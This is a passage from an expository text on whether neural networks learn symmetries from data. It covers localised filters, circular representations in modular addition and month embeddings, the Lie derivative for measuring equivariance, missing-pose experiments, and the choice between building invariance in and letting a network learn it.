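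The network was trained on artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels in two classes. In one class, the brightness of pixels was correlated over a distance of about 2.8 pixels, and in the other over about 5.6. The labels gave only the class. Nothing in the network's design indicated which pixels were neighbours, or that the same pattern could occur anywhere in the image.

A network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of the units each developed large weights in one small region and weights near zero elsewhere, and these regions were spread across the image. The remaining units had wave-like weights that extended over the whole image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the small regions covered the whole input, and the weights in them closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network that Ingrosso and Goldt trained on the same data.

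To measure how concentrated a unit's weights were, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²

If four weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 4/4² = 0.25. If all 784 weights are equal, it is 1/784, or about 0.001. During training the ratio rose for the localised units and stayed low for the others.

In the most informative test, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the original sharp-edged images with a second set that looked blurred. Every pair of pixels was correlated exactly as before, but the values followed a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its averages and pairwise correlations. The network classified these images almost as well, but none of its units became localised. In both sets, a pattern was equally likely to appear at any position, so this symmetry alone was not enough to produce local filters.

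The Gaussian images produced waves because of how their pixels are correlated. If the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, the table of all correlations can be broken down into sine and cosine waves that run across the whole image, so pairwise correlations favour no particular place. An edge, however, involves more than two pixels at once. In a simplified model with a single unit, Ingrosso and Goldt traced the localised weights to the way groups of four pixels vary together beyond what pairwise correlations account for. When they removed this part from the equation for the weights, the weights no longer became localised.

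The experiment used synthetic images and a network with only two layers. Fully connected networks trained to classify real photographs do not develop local filters by themselves. Other researchers have obtained such filters only with additional techniques, such as removing weights during training. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find a convolutional structure, but the conditions it needs may be uncommon in practice.

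### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The main one had a single layer.

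The input had a separate unit for each number, so it did not indicate that 5 comes after 4 or that 112 is next to 0. The network was trained on the correct answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, without being given a rule for addition or any information about circles or angles.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, which together define a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, determines how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network then combines the two points using the identities

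cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

For example, adding 5 to 10 on a twelve-hour clock gives 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.866, and 5 is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the combined angle, 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0. The second gives its sine, (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The combined angle is therefore 90 degrees, which is three o'clock. The score is 1 for the answer 3, 0.866 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.

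With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the correct one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network avoids such near-ties by using several circles, each with its own frequency. In the main network, five frequencies mattered: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, neighbouring numbers are about 45 degrees apart. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

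Such formulas could fit the activations by coincidence, so to test this, Nanda and colleagues also changed the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. Replacing the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the circles to produce its answers.

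The network first memorised the training pairs, soon answering all of them correctly but failing on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the key frequencies left in and with only those frequencies taken out. Both measures changed gradually before the jump, so the circles had been forming while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, accuracy on new pairs never jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing networks, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

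Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with other depths, other prime numbers and other amounts of training data. But networks can also solve the task another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that some networks multiply sines and cosines as above (the "clock") while others add the two points directly (the "pizza"). On the twelve-hour clock, adding the coordinates of 10 and 5 gives (−0.366, −0.366), which lies at 225 degrees. This is the average of 300 and 150, so doubling it gives 450 degrees, or 90 after a full turn, which is again three o'clock. For 1 + 2, the sum of the points lies at 45 degrees, and doubling that also gives 90.

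Unlike the clock method, the pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, such as 12 and 6 on a clock face, because their points add up to zero and leave no direction to double. With a prime such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly cancel, and the network needs other circles to add them. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the architecture or starting weights could determine which method a network learned, and that some networks used both. Two networks can therefore learn the same symmetry and give the same answers but compute them differently.

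### Months, chords and stars

Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that in language models pre-trained only on text, the activations for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Researchers can see such a circle by plotting the activations along the few directions in which they differ most.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, propose that the circle comes from how often words occur near each other. Their theory concerns word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that simple models learn for each word from these frequencies alone. For two words i and j, it starts from the score

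M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The score is 0 for words that occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 for three times as often, and −1 for a third as often.

Suppose the four seasons had these scores:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
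| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Training an embedding amounts to finding coordinates for each word so that multiplying the matching coordinates of two words and adding the products gives their value in this table. Two coordinates per word are enough here: winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1). For winter and summer, for example, 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1. The four points are equally spaced on a circle in the order of the seasons, although the table only contains values for pairs of words.

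This works because each score depends only on how many seasons apart the two words are. Karkada and colleagues call this a translation symmetry, because moving both words forward one season doesn't change the score. They prove that when words form a repeating cycle with this symmetry, their embeddings are made of sine and cosine waves. The blurred images produced waves in Ingrosso and Goldt's network for the same reason. The slowest wave gives a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. For historical years, which do not repeat, the theory predicts an open curve. The predictions closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of language models.

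Karkada and colleagues also removed all the information about which months occur together, and the months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which is also a verb). Other words made up for the loss. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near December than near August, so it indirectly places the two months in different parts of the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Removing a few sentences about the calendar from the training text would therefore probably not remove the circle.

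Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. In a sample of Wikipedia, they found that the number of months between two month names accounted for 87% of the variation in the month scores, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. They also studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving a piece into another key, or exchanging major and minor in a certain way, leaves the chord statistics nearly the same. This symmetry implies that the chords lie on circles, while the chord statistics determine which circle is largest and how far the minor chords are shifted from the major ones. The largest was the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that two positions lie in exactly the same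 direction.

The third example from Storan and colleagues was a map of the night sky that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found in language models in 2026. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the activations for 188 stars and constellations match their true positions on the celestial sphere with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the names are shuffled. Storan and colleagues looked for a source of this map in word statistics. Four star-watching guides gave a similarity of 0.55, well above chance but much weaker than the model's. The Wikipedia sample, about 130 times as large, showed no relation, because most of its uses of the words had nothing to do with the sky. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would match the model's similarity. The model could plausibly have trained on that much, but this is an estimate, not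 a measurement of its training data.

The symmetry explanation is therefore strongest for word embeddings, where a proof and an experiment that altered the statistics both support it. For language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match the observed ones. Language models also use context in ways that the theory doesn't cover. For example, when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. The theory applies only to groups of words whose statistics have a symmetry. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because they have this symmetry, and they expect that many other groups of words lack it.

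### Abstraction and the parts a network uses

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposes a general account of this kind of learning. He addresses an old problem for philosophers who hold that all ideas come from experience. Every triangle anyone has seen had particular angles and sides, so it is unclear how experience could produce the idea of a triangle in general. Buckner answers that a learner can transform what it sees in several stages, each of which makes irrelevant variation matter less. He calls this process transformational abstraction, and argues that deep convolutional networks use it to reduce the effect of differences in the position, size and orientation of objects.

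The family-tree network fits this account well. Most of its units discarded nationality, and the code for the first person discarded that person's sex, which the answers did not require. Ingrosso and Goldt's localised units fit it only in combination with the next layer. Each unit responds to one region, so together they preserve a pattern's position, and position stops mattering only when the output averages over them. The month circle is harder to describe as discarding anything, because it mainly preserves how far apart the months are. Buckner's account explains why a network treats different inputs as the same, but explains less about how it arranges the differences that remain.

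Any account based on inspecting a network is also open to the objection that the network may not use the patterns researchers can read in its activations. For example, we could add a hidden unit to the smoke-detector network that records which detector went off, and give it an outgoing weight of zero. Anyone who inspected the unit could tell where the fire was, but the unit would have no effect on the alarm. Hinton could not fully answer this objection by inspecting the weights, because he did not remove a unit and observe the result. Nanda and colleagues answered it for their network by removing the key frequencies.

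Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not move six steps around a circle of months, even though it represents the months on one.

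Feucht and colleagues established this by patching, which means copying part of the activations from one run of the model into another. They copied the part that carries the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February, whatever the original question was. When they instead copied that part from the question about August into an unrelated addition, the model tended to output 14. Across all the months questions, it produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114, and it never produced a month.

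In the same experiment, the model gave different numbers after patching for sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both stand for September. At that stage, it had not yet discarded differences that don't affect the answer. For questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching still recovered the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. So the model had often added correctly and made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

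The model adds using circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, rather than every 12. The circle that repeats every 10 encodes the last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 lie at the same point on it. Feucht and colleagues located these circles using only ordinary additions and then used them to change the model's answers to calendar questions. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the activations to the positions for 6 should change the answer to June, and shifts of this kind did move the model's answers towards the intended month. Because the intervention worked on a different task, it is evidence that the model uses the circles, and that they are not only a convenient way to describe its activations.

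However, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times their usual size for the intervention to work, which suggests that these features alone may not fully control what the later layers do. The experiments also tested only arithmetic with dates and times, in one fairly small model, so the month circle could still affect other answers, such as which month goes with a description of the weather.

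## Does a learned invariance hold beyond the training examples?

Suppose a network has to copy five-digit binary numbers, with one input and one output for each digit. If the input is 10110, the correct output is 10110. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus designed a test in which the network trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, and then has to copy odd numbers, which end in 1. People usually copy the odd numbers without trouble. When *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the test, a network without hidden units failed it.

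The delta rule explains the failure. A weight changes by Δw = η(y − ŷ)x, and the fifth input x is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading from that input never change. The correct fifth output is also always 0, so the network learns to output 0 there. If the unused weights start at 0, the trained network copies 10111 (23) as 10110 (22). If they start at random values, a 1 in the last place also changes the other four outputs. The smoke-detector network had the same problem because every recorded fire set off both detectors, so its training data lacked the variation it needed.

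In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, Marcus (1998) concluded that the kind of network popular at the time could not extend a universal rule, such as "copy every digit", outside the space of its training examples. He suggested that a symbol-manipulating architecture might avoid this limitation. In a 2003 chapter, he compared the rule to the copy operation in a computer's machine language, which works on any content.

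However, *Extrapolation in NLP* also tested a convolutional network trained on the same data, and it copied the odd numbers correctly. The network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns from the first four digits also applies to the fifth. Its designers supplied the information missing from the training data by building the network to treat all positions alike.

The comparison with people is also not entirely fair. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that the copying rule is obvious to people because they can see which output position matches which input position. A fully connected network is not given this information at the start. If we shuffled the five outputs, the task would be just as hard for the network, but a person who had seen only even numbers would have to work out where the last digit goes.

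### Measuring learned equivariance

Image networks rarely have an input that was always zero in training, so their invariance usually fails by degrees. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the failure with a tool from calculus. They shift the image by a small amount t, run the network, undo the shift on the output, and subtract the output for the original image. Then they divide by t and let t shrink towards zero:

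Lf(x) = lim (t→0) [Tₜ⁻¹f(Tₜx) − f(x)] / t

Here Tₜ is the shift and Tₜ⁻¹ undoes it. If the network is equivariant, the result is zero. If its output is only a score for each class, the output has no shift to undo, and the formula measures how fast the scores change as the image moves.

Suppose a phone camera gives a picture a score of 0.90 for containing a face, and the score falls to 0.89 when the picture moves by a tenth of a pixel. The rate of change is about −0.01/0.1 = −0.1 per pixel, and its square is 0.01. Gruver and colleagues average these squares over many images and the network's outputs, and call the result the local equivariance error.

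A large shift is a series of small ones, so a network whose Lie derivative was zero for every possible image would also be invariant to large shifts. But researchers can only test a sample of images. A network could have almost no error on upright chairs and still fail on a chair lying on its side. To check whether their results held beyond tiny shifts, Gruver and colleagues repeated the comparison with shifts of up to ten pixels and found similar trends.

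A study measured equivariance in 410 image classifiers that other developers had trained. More accurate networks tended to be more equivariant. Among networks of equal accuracy, convolutional ones were not significantly more equivariant than transformers, and some transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. This is surprising because convolution is supposed to guarantee equivariance to shifts, whereas a transformer has to learn most of it.

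The guarantee fails because of aliasing, in which a pixel grid too coarse for a fine pattern records it as a coarser one. At ten evenly spaced pixels, for example, a wave that repeats nine times has the same values as a wave that repeats once. When the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, the coarser wave moves by the wrong amount and possibly in the wrong direction. Wheels in films seem to turn backwards for the same reason, because the camera takes too few pictures per second to follow the spokes. Convolutional networks produce aliasing when they reduce the resolution of their internal maps. Their non-linear units also produce it, because cutting off negative values creates sharp corners, which contain fine detail. Transformers have non-linear units too, and they start by cutting the image into patches, which can also cause aliasing.

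One remedy is to blur the internal maps before reducing their resolution. In comparisons by Gruver and colleagues, blurring lowered a convolutional network's error, but larger networks, more data and newer training methods lowered it more. They could not always tell why. For example, one of the newer methods relied heavily on mixing photographs, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

All the kinds of network were less equivariant on test images than on training images. The networks had trained on ordinary photographs, and the gap was larger for unfamiliar images, such as microscope pictures of tissue and photographs of retinas. The gap was about the same size for transformers and convolutional networks.

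Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of new images, while six networks with built-in rotation symmetry had error rates between 0.68% and 2.28%. The training set contained all ten digits at a wide range of angles, so this experiment tested the model on new handwriting but not on new combinations of digit and angle.

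### How learned invariance differs from the built-in kind

Two networks can be equally accurate on rotated images without being invariant in the same way. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022) trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten with built-in equivariance to 45-degree rotations. All twenty were trained on randomly rotated digits and reached over 98% accuracy.

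Kvinge and colleagues then checked whether rotating a digit rotated the internal maps in each layer. In the ordinary networks, this equivariance hardly changed during training, apart from a small jump at the start. But the output and the features just before it became more invariant. The networks therefore seem to get most of their invariance from the final layers, which agrees with what Bruintjes and colleagues found for quarter turns. However, the main test assumes that each map rotates in place. It would miss a layer in which rotation moves a pattern from one channel to another, just as swapping the thermometer readings exchanged the values of hidden units A and B.

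On unfamiliar images, the final features of the ordinary networks were less invariant than those of the networks with built-in invariance, but far more invariant than those of untrained networks. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance carries over "mildly". At the output, however, the untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because they barely responded to the input. Similarly, a smoke-detector network with both weights at zero is invariant to swapping the detectors, but it never sounds the alarm. So when a network gives the same output for rotated versions of a very unfamiliar image, the network may have recognised the object in each version, or it may be insensitive to the whole image.

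*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, which found separate features for each transformation in networks trained on augmented data, also measured how this affects the output. It compared three kinds of network on digits in four orientations, leaving out the 9 because it resembles an upside-down 6. All three trained on rotated copies. The first also had quarter-turn invariance built in, the second had nothing added, and the third had a loss that penalized different scores for different orientations.

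| Network | Accuracy | Change in scores under rotation | Similarity of the pixels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The second column of numbers is half the squared distance between the scores for the original and the rotated digit. The last column compares the parts of the image that drove each decision, after rotating them back into alignment. The first two networks have almost the same accuracy because classification depends only on which score is highest. If rotation lowers the score for "3" from 20 to 8 and no other score exceeds 2, the answer is still 3. The change in scores depends on how large the scores are, so 98.6 means little by itself, but score size does not explain the low similarity of 0.17.

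To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation alone deteriorated quickly, even when the blend contained only a little clothing. The network with built-in invariance and the one trained with the penalty stayed close to invariant. But the penalty lowered accuracy, apparently because a network can also reduce the penalty by responding less to every change in the image, including changes that distinguish one digit from another. The researchers proved that minimising the penalty alone never increases a simple linear network's greatest sensitivity to its input, and they measured reduced sensitivity in the larger networks.

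Aliasing can explain why this result differs from that of Gruver and colleagues, who found no advantage for built-in symmetry on unfamiliar images. A quarter turn moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel's position, so it causes no aliasing and a network can be exactly invariant to it. A shift of half a pixel falls between the grid points, where convolution gives no exact guarantee.

### One missing pose

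In these experiments, developers trained the networks on every kind of object in every orientation. In everyday life, a child turns toys in every direction but sees a wardrobe from only a few sides. If the child has learned from the toys that turning an object does not change what it is, this should help the child recognize a wardrobe lying on its back.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks transfer an invariance in this way. They rotated images of handwritten digits to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. They trained the networks on nine of the digits at all eight angles, and on the remaining digit, for example the 5, at every angle except upright. They then tested whether the networks could recognise upright 5s. They repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits.

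A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did almost as well on new images of the familiar combinations as on the training images. Their accuracy was considerably lower on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, and it did not produce the sudden late improvement seen in modular addition.

All three architectures improved gradually as Perin and Deny used more closely spaced angles, and with enough angles they recognised the missing pose. Turning a digit by a few degrees changes it only slightly, so the training set then includes 5s that look much like the upright one. If the networks had learned a general rule that rotation does not matter, we would expect accuracy to rise suddenly and no longer depend on similar training examples.

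### Why nearby examples matter

Perin and Deny explain the results with the theory of infinitely wide networks. As the number of units in each layer grows, and if the weights have a suitable scale, a trained network's predictions approach those of kernel regression, a simpler method. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. To predict a new image's label, kernel regression adds up the image's similarities to all the training images, each multiplied by a number chosen to fit the training labels. The network's architecture determines the kernel, and in this limit training does not change it.

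The theory is easiest to follow with two digits, labelled +1 and −1. Perin and Deny arrange all their rotated versions in a ring so that the two digits alternate. They assume that the similarity between two images depends only on how many steps apart they are on the ring. The table of similarities then breaks down into waves around the ring, as the table of seasons did. Each wave has a strength, λ. If we leave one image out of training, the error in its predicted label is

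ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

where λ_N is the strength of the fastest wave and ⟨ ⟩ means the average over all the waves. The fastest wave alternates between plus and minus at every step, exactly as the labels do. The stronger it is compared with the other waves, the smaller the error. If the correct label is +1, the prediction is 1 − ε, so the network chooses the right digit when ε is less than 1.

Suppose there are only four images, in the order upright 4, upright 6, upside-down 4, upside-down 6, and the upright 4 is missing from training. Let b be the similarity between neighbours, which are different digits, and let a be the similarity between the two poses of one digit. Each image has similarity 1 to itself. The four waves then have strengths 1 + 2b + a, 1 − a, 1 − a and 1 − 2b + a, and the last belongs to the alternating wave.

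With b = 0.5 and a = 0.2, an upright 4 looks more like a 6 than like an upside-down 4. The strengths are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and their inverses are 0.45, 1.25, 1.25 and 5, which average 1.99. The error is 5/1.99 = 2.51, so the prediction is −1.51 and the method misclassifies the upright 4 as a 6.

| Similarity of different digits (b) | Similarity of two poses of one digit (a) | Error ε | Prediction (correct: +1) |
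|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Making the digits less alike brings the prediction just above zero in the second row. Making the two poses more alike, as smaller turns would, brings it close to the correct label in the third. Perin and Deny identify these two conditions for success: the classes must be far enough apart, and the versions of each object close enough together. The calculation uses only how similar the images are, and the kernel is fixed, so seeing other digits at every angle does not make an upright 5 more similar to a sideways 5.

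Built-in invariance is a special case of the same formula. If a convolutional network averages each of its maps over the whole image before the output, its last layer receives the same input for every shifted copy of a digit. Then a is 1, the strengths 1 − a are zero, their inverses are infinite and the error is zero. Perin and Deny found that this architecture generalised perfectly to shifts missing from the training examples. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer did not generalise well even to shifts.

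Real digits do not form an evenly spaced ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make them fit the formula. They compared the accuracy the formula predicted with that of an ordinary network of finite width, using 13 examples of each digit. Both accuracies rose similarly as the number of angles increased. The formula worked less well for the convolutional network with averaging at the end. That network had surprisingly low errors for missing rotations, although nobody had built rotation into it. Perin and Deny suspect that it uses local patterns that survive rotation, but they cannot fully explain the result.

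Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not already built into their architecture. Their experiments support this for handwritten digits, but the general claim is less certain. Real networks change their features during training, which a fixed kernel cannot do, and Perin and Deny accept that such networks might learn some symmetries. The family-tree and modular-addition networks in the previous section both developed features that helped with examples outside their training data.

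### A training set that is too symmetrical

Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, studied a learner that falls between these two cases. It uses kernel regression but also adjusts the kernel, which is its measure of similarity. After fitting the training data, it calculates which input directions most affect its predictions, gives them more weight in the kernel, and fits the data again. It can learn features, although it is not a neural network and does not use gradient descent.

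The task was addition modulo 61, which has 61 × 61 = 3,721 possible sums. After training on a random half of them, the learner answered all the others correctly. Tomàs and colleagues then trained it on every sum except the 61 doubles, such as 5 + 5. It now had almost twice as much training data, but it got 0% of the doubles right.

In this training set, every sum has a mirror image with the same answer, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Doubles are their own mirror images. Tomàs and colleagues moved one randomly chosen sum from training to the test. If it was 3 + 8, then 8 + 3 stayed in training without its mirror image. With one of the two kernels they used, accuracy on the held-out sums rose from 0% to 98%. When they instead removed sums together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero no matter how many pairs they removed.

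Addition has other symmetries besides the swap. For example, adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second turns 5 + 5 into 6 + 4 without changing the answer. A learner that has discovered this symmetry can work out a double from the other sums. But when Tomàs and colleagues inspected the features learned from the symmetrical training set, they found only the swap. Swapping the numbers in 5 + 5 gives 5 + 5 again, so it does not connect a double with any sum in the training set.

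They tested this explanation by giving a new learner the features that encoded the swap and training it on a random half of the sums modulo 29. It could answer exactly those held-out sums whose mirror image was in the training set. In another test, they kept the symmetrical training set but started the learner with features for a different reflection, and it answered all the held-out sums correctly. The failure therefore depends on the features the learner starts with, not only on the symmetry of the training data.

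The learner also failed when it trained on every sum except one, so the effect does not depend on there being 61 missing sums. If the missing sum is 3 + 8, we can use a reflection that swaps the two numbers, then subtracts 5 from the first and adds 5 to the second. This leaves 3 + 8 and some other sums, such as 4 + 9, unchanged, and pairs off the rest, for example 4 + 8 with 3 + 9. Every sum has a reflection like this that leaves it unchanged, so removing any one sum leaves a symmetrical training set.

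The size of the effect varied with the kernel and the task. With the second kernel, removing 100 random sums raised accuracy on addition to 62%, and removing 200 raised it to 91%. On multiplication, accuracy with the first kernel reached 98% after about 20 removals. Tomàs and colleagues have not proved why a symmetrical training set leads the learner to only one symmetry, and they did not test neural networks. Modular addition is also unusual because its symmetries connect all the sums that have the same answer, whereas no rotation or shift turns one person's handwritten 5 into another's. But the experiment shows that the number of training examples can be a poor predictor of whether a learner will generalise.

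### What the ensemble proofs assume

Some mathematical results are much more favourable to learned symmetry. As Perin and Deny report, Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that ensembles of infinitely wide networks become equivariant when they train on perfectly augmented data. Nordenfors and Flinth proved the same for ensembles of finite-width networks, in the theorem described earlier. In both proofs, the equivariance also holds outside the training set.

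The two mirror-image smoke-detector networks, with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), show how this is possible. Given the inputs (3, 7), which no smoke detector would send, the first network outputs 3.4 and the second 6.6, which average 5. Given (7, 3), they output 6.6 and 3.4, which also average 5. The average is symmetric because the two networks' weights mirror each other, so the symmetry holds for every input, including ones unlike any in training.

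The pairing holds after training only if the data contain every transformed version of each example with the correct label. Perin and Deny's experiment breaks this condition by withholding one pose of one digit. Suppose a network trains without upright 5s. If we rotate everything by 45 degrees, we get a network that trained on a different set, one without 5s tilted by 45 degrees. The two networks are therefore no longer equally likely results of the same training, and averaging many networks need not restore the symmetry. The ensemble proofs assume complete augmentation, which Perin and Deny's experiment lacks, so its results do not contradict the proofs.

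The proofs also concern only the average of many networks, whereas the fragile invariance in the clothing experiment belonged to single networks. Nor do they guarantee that an invariant answer is correct. The average of 5 for (3, 7) is the same in both orders, but nothing in the data makes it correct. The doubles in modular addition are an extreme case. Swapping the two numbers in 5 + 5 changes nothing, so any learner is invariant to the swap, even one that gets every double wrong.

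A developer can meet the assumption for quarter turns of flat images by having a program rotate every training image. But rotating a photo of the front of a chair can't show the back of the chair. For changes of viewpoint like this, the training data contain whatever views people happened to record, so they resemble Perin and Deny's incomplete set more than the complete one in the proofs.

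## Is it better to build an invariance in or to let the network learn it?

In Perin and Deny's experiments, a network with built-in invariance to shifts handled positions missing from its training data and ordinary networks did not, which seems to favour building symmetries in. But the developers of some very successful scientific systems have removed built-in symmetries, and studies comparing the two approaches at larger scales have produced conflicting results.

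### The group-invariance theorem

Building in an invariance restricts the weights, which could leave a network unable to do its task. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that this cannot happen in one simple type of network, the perceptron. A perceptron, as they defined it, applies a fixed set of yes-or-no tests to an image, multiplies each result (1 or 0) by a weight, and answers yes if the sum of the products exceeds a threshold.

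The theorem concerns a finite group of transformations, such as the four quarter turns. Suppose no transformation in the group changes the correct answer, and transforming any test gives another test in the set. If some perceptron computes the answer correctly, then so does a perceptron that gives equal weights to tests that the group's transformations turn into one another.

The proof works by averaging. Suppose the smoke alarm should sound when at least one detector goes off. Weights of 0.9 and 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 achieve this. Swapping the detectors doesn't change the correct answer, so weights of 0.6 and 0.9 work too. Now average the two sets, which gives 0.75 for both detectors. For any input, the new sum is the average of the two old sums. If both old sums are above the threshold, so is their average, and if neither is above it, their average isn't either. The new network therefore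 always gives the right answer. For a larger group G, the averaged weight of a test φ is

ā(φ) = (1/|G|) Σ a(φg)

where |G| is the number of transformations, a is the original weight, and φg is the test φ applied after the transformation g. Every test in an orbit gets the same average.

The theorem guarantees that suitable equal weights exist, but not that training will find them. Minsky and Papert used it mainly to prove what perceptrons cannot do. One example is parity, which is whether the number of black pixels is odd. We can rewrite any perceptron so that each test checks whether all the pixels in some set are black. Shuffling the pixels doesn't change the parity, so tests that examine the same number of pixels can have equal weights. The sum is then a polynomial in the number of black pixels, and its degree is at most the largest number of pixels that any test examines. As the number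 of black pixels rises from 0 to n, the total number of pixels, the answer changes n times. The polynomial must therefore cross the threshold n times, so its degree is at least n, and at least one test must examine the whole image.

### Weight sharing

A convolutional network applies the same idea to shifts. It repeats one test, such as checking for a vertical edge, at every position. Adding up the results with equal weights in effect counts the edges, and the count doesn't depend on where they are.

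Sharing weights also makes the network much smaller. Suppose a layer turns an 8 by 8 pixel image into a map of the same size. If every unit has its own weight for every pixel, the layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. If the layer must be equivariant to shifts, the weight between a pixel and a unit can depend only on the pixel's position relative to the unit. This leaves 64 different weights if the image wraps around at the edges. Designers usually also limit each unit to a small patch, and a 3 by 3 pixel patch leaves only nine.

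In 2016 Taco Cohen and Max Welling extended convolution to other groups, including rotations. For quarter turns, the first layer applies its filter in four orientations, so the same nine weights produce four maps. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each map and moves it into the next map's place. Later layers preserve this pattern, and adding up the maps at the end makes the output invariant.

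For three-dimensional data, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, give the general rule. The weight from a feature at position x′ with orientation R′ to a unit at position x with orientation R is

k(Rᵀ(x′ − x), RᵀR′)

Rᵀ undoes the rotation R, so the weight depends only on the feature's position and orientation relative to the unit, which don't change when the whole scene rotates.

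In tests on molecules by Vadgama and colleagues, a pass through the data took about ten times as long with the extra orientations as without them. A design that makes each weight depend only on the distance between two points needs less computation, but it discards the direction between them and was less accurate.

Training can also lead an ordinary network towards shared weights. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) reports that networks trained on images and their mirrored copies ended up close to group-convolutional networks.

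### Does the advantage survive more data and computation?

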